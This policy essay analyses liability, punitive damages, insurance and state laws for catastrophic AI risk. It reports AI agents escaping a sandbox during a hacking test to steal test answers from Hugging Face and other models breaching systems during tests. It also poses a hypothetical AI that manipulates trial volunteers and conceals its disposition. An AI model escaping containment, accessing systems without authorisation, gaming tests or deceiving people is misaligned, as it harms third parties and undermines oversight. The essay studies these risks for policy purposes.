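Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion in assets and its model could cause a $100 billion disaster. A $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of that disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Society's expected gain is 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million, twice the safeguard's cost. The developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so its expected gain is only 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million. Under strict liability, it would not buy the safeguard, and neither would any developer with less than $50 billion in assets.

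Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care is not liable. The table gives the expected costs, including the price of the safeguard, if a negligent developer is liable for the whole disaster.

| Who bears the cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $300 million | $250 million |
| The developer under strict liability | $60 million | $90 million |
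| The developer under negligence | $60 million | $50 million |

Under negligence, this developer would buy the safeguard only if it expected a court to require it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that courts would require enough. Courts look for well-established precautions, and nobody knows whether those are adequate for advanced AI. A developer that completed the standard training, red-teaming and evaluations would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that users could bypass the safeguards.

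Neither rule gives a company a financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets once it is bad enough to bankrupt the company. Weil adds that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might still stop the courts from functioning. The fiduciary remedy of surrendering profits, which suits hidden commissions, doesn't help either, because a developer normally earns nothing from a disaster.

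### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows who owes duties to whom when an AI system harms a stranger, though it was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off some safety filters and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents escaped and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face, apparently without any human telling them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

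No user had delegated a task to these agents, so OpenAI owed nobody a fiduciary duty of loyalty when it ran the test. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would not have changed this, because its duties protect users. Even perfectly enforced fiduciary duties to users would have made no difference beforehand.

A duty of care fits better because it also covers outsiders such as Hugging Face. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control such systems. Lawfare notes that OpenAI's account did not describe the failure as negligence or a badly configured sandbox, but a court would not have to accept that account. As a precaution, a second AI system could have read the tested models' outputs and looked for anything unexpected, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack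 other companies?* (2026).

It is less clear that the duty would have made OpenAI take that precaution. Suppose a developer sees a 1 per cent chance that its agents will escape during a test and cause $5 million of damage. Its expected liability is $50,000, so liability alone gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention, and $50,000 buys very little monitoring. Compensation is based on the harm that happened, and an escape like this may do little harm while revealing a much larger danger.

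The threat of prison does not depend on a company's assets, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties as one remedy. But hacking laws generally require intent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 hacking law and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence. Such an offence might still not cover an internal test, in which the developer releases nothing.

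### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Weil proposes charging companies for that risk when a smaller incident reveals it. In one example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. A more capable system might have hidden the same disposition until it could do far more damage. The court would therefore award compensation for the injuries, plus punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took.

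*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* in a particular case:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub>/*E*<sub>A</sub>).

*N* is the expected harm from the company's conduct for which nobody could collect compensation in practice. *C*<sub>P</sub> is this plaintiff's compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm for which people could collect. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the catastrophic risk is linked to this plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0 if they leave that risk unchanged. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure over all compensable harm.

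In the earlier example, the developer could not pay $80 billion of the $100 billion in harm from the disaster, so without the safeguard *N* is 0.003 × $80 billion = $240 million. Leaving aside what the developer could pay after the disaster itself, suppose it also expects smaller incidents to cause $120 million of harm. If a hacked company wins $2 million in compensation and its injury has an average link to the catastrophe, the company receives an extra $240 million × 2/120 = $4 million. If the link is twice as strong as average, the extra amount is $8 million.

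This would restore the developer's reason to buy the safeguard. The safeguard cuts *N* by $80 million, and expected punitive damages fall by the same amount if courts measure the risk correctly. With the $20 million the developer already gained, its total gain is $100 million, which equals the safeguard's value to society.

The main weakness of Weil's proposal is that it depends on near misses. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. For hacking, near misses no longer seem rare. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and Tech Policy Press describes a model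 that tried to breach the test infrastructure of the UK's AI Security Institute. But there might be no near misses before an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court's guideline is that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In the example they are only twice the compensation, but they would have to be 20 times the compensation if the expected harm from smaller incidents were $12 million instead of $120 million. The guideline is therefore most restrictive when near misses are rare or do little damage, as the Hugging Face incident apparently did.

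A developer could also prevent small, embarrassing incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. The formula's third term discourages this by adding the most to the award when preventing the injury would also have reduced the larger risk. But a court would have to estimate how closely the two are linked, as well as *N*, and both estimates require technical evidence about the system. Weil wants safety researchers to develop methods for making these estimates, and accepts that regulators may need to approve models before release if near misses turn out to be unlikely.

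### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, and to carry more of it as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a talk listed by Harvard College (2026). The developer in the example would not buy full cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. If the law made it insure for the full $100 billion, and the probabilities are treated as annual, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $300 million a year without the safeguard and $200 million with it. The developer would buy the safeguard because doing so would cut its premium by $100 million a year.

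This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard is there and reduces the risk. Otherwise the safeguard saves the developer nothing, whereas without insurance it would at least have protected the developer's own $20 billion. Shavell concluded in 1986 that compulsory insurance could therefore make people less careful, and *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) reached the same result. Compulsory insurance still discourages developers from building models that aren't worth the premium, but it relies even more than ordinary liability on technical verification to influence their choice of safeguards.

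Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to fail at regulating AI safety. Cyber insurers often set premiums by revenue or industry because they could not measure their customers' security, and many kept using questionnaires to avoid losing business. Lawyers sometimes kept the causes of an incident out of the records in case of a lawsuit, so insurers could not learn which safeguards worked.

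Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that insurers would have to pool their money to cover catastrophic AI risk, so they would not compete and customers could not avoid inspections by going elsewhere. Trout adds that the leading developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk, and that an unavoidable premium would correct for their optimism. This answers the point about losing customers, but pooling money does not help insurers learn which safeguards prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

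Insurance may not be available either. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether a new risk is insurable and strains five more. Covering $100 billion would take 2,000 of the largest dedicated AI policies described earlier. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance also can't replace liability, because a company that owes nothing for harm has little reason to insure against it.

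### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The current figures are in the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. The owners of each reactor site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Including the insurance and a possible 5 per cent surcharge, the total is about $16.3 billion.

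The company that operates a nuclear reactor is liable for an accident even if it was not careless, and claims go to it alone, not to its suppliers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) calls this "strict channelling". Victims therefore know whom to claim from, and insurers know which company's conduct to watch. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

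No American accident has exhausted even the first layer. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) compares the scheme with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy because the industry does not bear the full cost of its worst accidents.

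A cap of $16.3 billion would be too low for the AI developer in the example. If its insurance covered everything up to the cap, the $50 million safeguard would cut its premium by only $16.3 million, less than the $20 million it would gain with no scheme. Trout therefore wants a cap well above what developers could pay themselves, but suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would reduce their activity without making them more careful. Weil rejects the nuclear model, arguing that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is compensation. For a $100 billion disaster, Trout's cap would preserve the developer's full incentive to adopt the safeguard. But Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone, and $200 billion is less than 2 per cent of that.

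Nuclear safety has also never depended on liability alone. A company needs a licence to build or operate a reactor. The insurers' engineers inspect plants, as does the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The institute once got two senior executives removed by telling their company's board and the NRC that the executives had ignored warnings. The precedent therefore supports combining liability with technical verification.

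Nuclear power's verification would be harder to copy for AI than its insurance. Weil points out that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody has an equivalent set of rules for advanced AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI (the most capable models), but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Instruments can detect a radioactive release, whereas insurers and developers might dispute whether an event counts as an AI incident.

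### A mutual, catastrophe bonds and the state

Trout and colleagues suggest three further sources of money. One is a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer jointly owned by the developers. Members would pay for one another's disasters, so they would have a reason to supervise one another and to fund safety research that benefits everyone. Nuclear operators already have such a mutual, which requires its members to join the industry's inspection body.

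The supervision is probably more useful than the money. The cost of a reactor accident can be shared across 95 reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If five developers had $20 billion each, paying for a $100 billion disaster would take everything they owned. The developers are also close rivals, and useful supervision might require them to show one another weaknesses in unreleased models.

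Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, who put up money in advance, earn interest and lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. Holding the money in advance means it is available when victims need it, but also makes the cover expensive. Such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. Their price could show how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. But investors know much less than developers about the models, so someone would still have to assess the risk before the bonds were sold.

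Only a government has enough money to cover the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects that needed cover. This lasted until the federal government agreed to share future losses. Trout and colleagues report evidence that this backstop encouraged companies to take less care. They propose that the government require something in return, such as security standards, and give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models. Without such conditions, a backstop would only compensate people after a disaster.

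### What three states require in advance

California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws that regulate large frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Illinois will also require an independent audit every year from 2028.

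These duties apply before anyone is hurt, do not depend on a company's ability to pay for a disaster, and protect strangers as well as users. They could also strengthen a later negligence case, because a published framework is evidence of the precautions the developer considered reasonable. But the developer largely decides what to promise, and California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer that promised the $50 million safeguard and left it out would save $49 million after paying the maximum penalty for a single violation.

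Arnold and Llerena found that arguably none of the three laws required the Hugging Face incident to be reported. The laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether OpenAI's agents met all the conditions of the fourth category. If a report had been required, it would have contained little more than a date and a short summary, so the public would have learned less from it than from OpenAI's voluntary account.

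Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless prefer reporting to liability because it produces data that insurers and regulators lack. The two approaches are compatible, but another Illinois bill would have weakened liability. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing SB 3444, which would shield frontier developers from liability even if their models killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, and that Anthropic was backing an opposing bill. Under such an exemption, the developer in the earlier example would gain nothing from the safeguard, rather than $20 million.

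None of the three laws sets a standard for the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped from. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that another of Senator Warner's bills, the Secure AI Development Act, would require developers to test advanced models securely before release. An inspector could check a sandbox before a test without understanding the model inside it. Because a sandbox is ordinary software, engineers may also be able to prove some of its properties.
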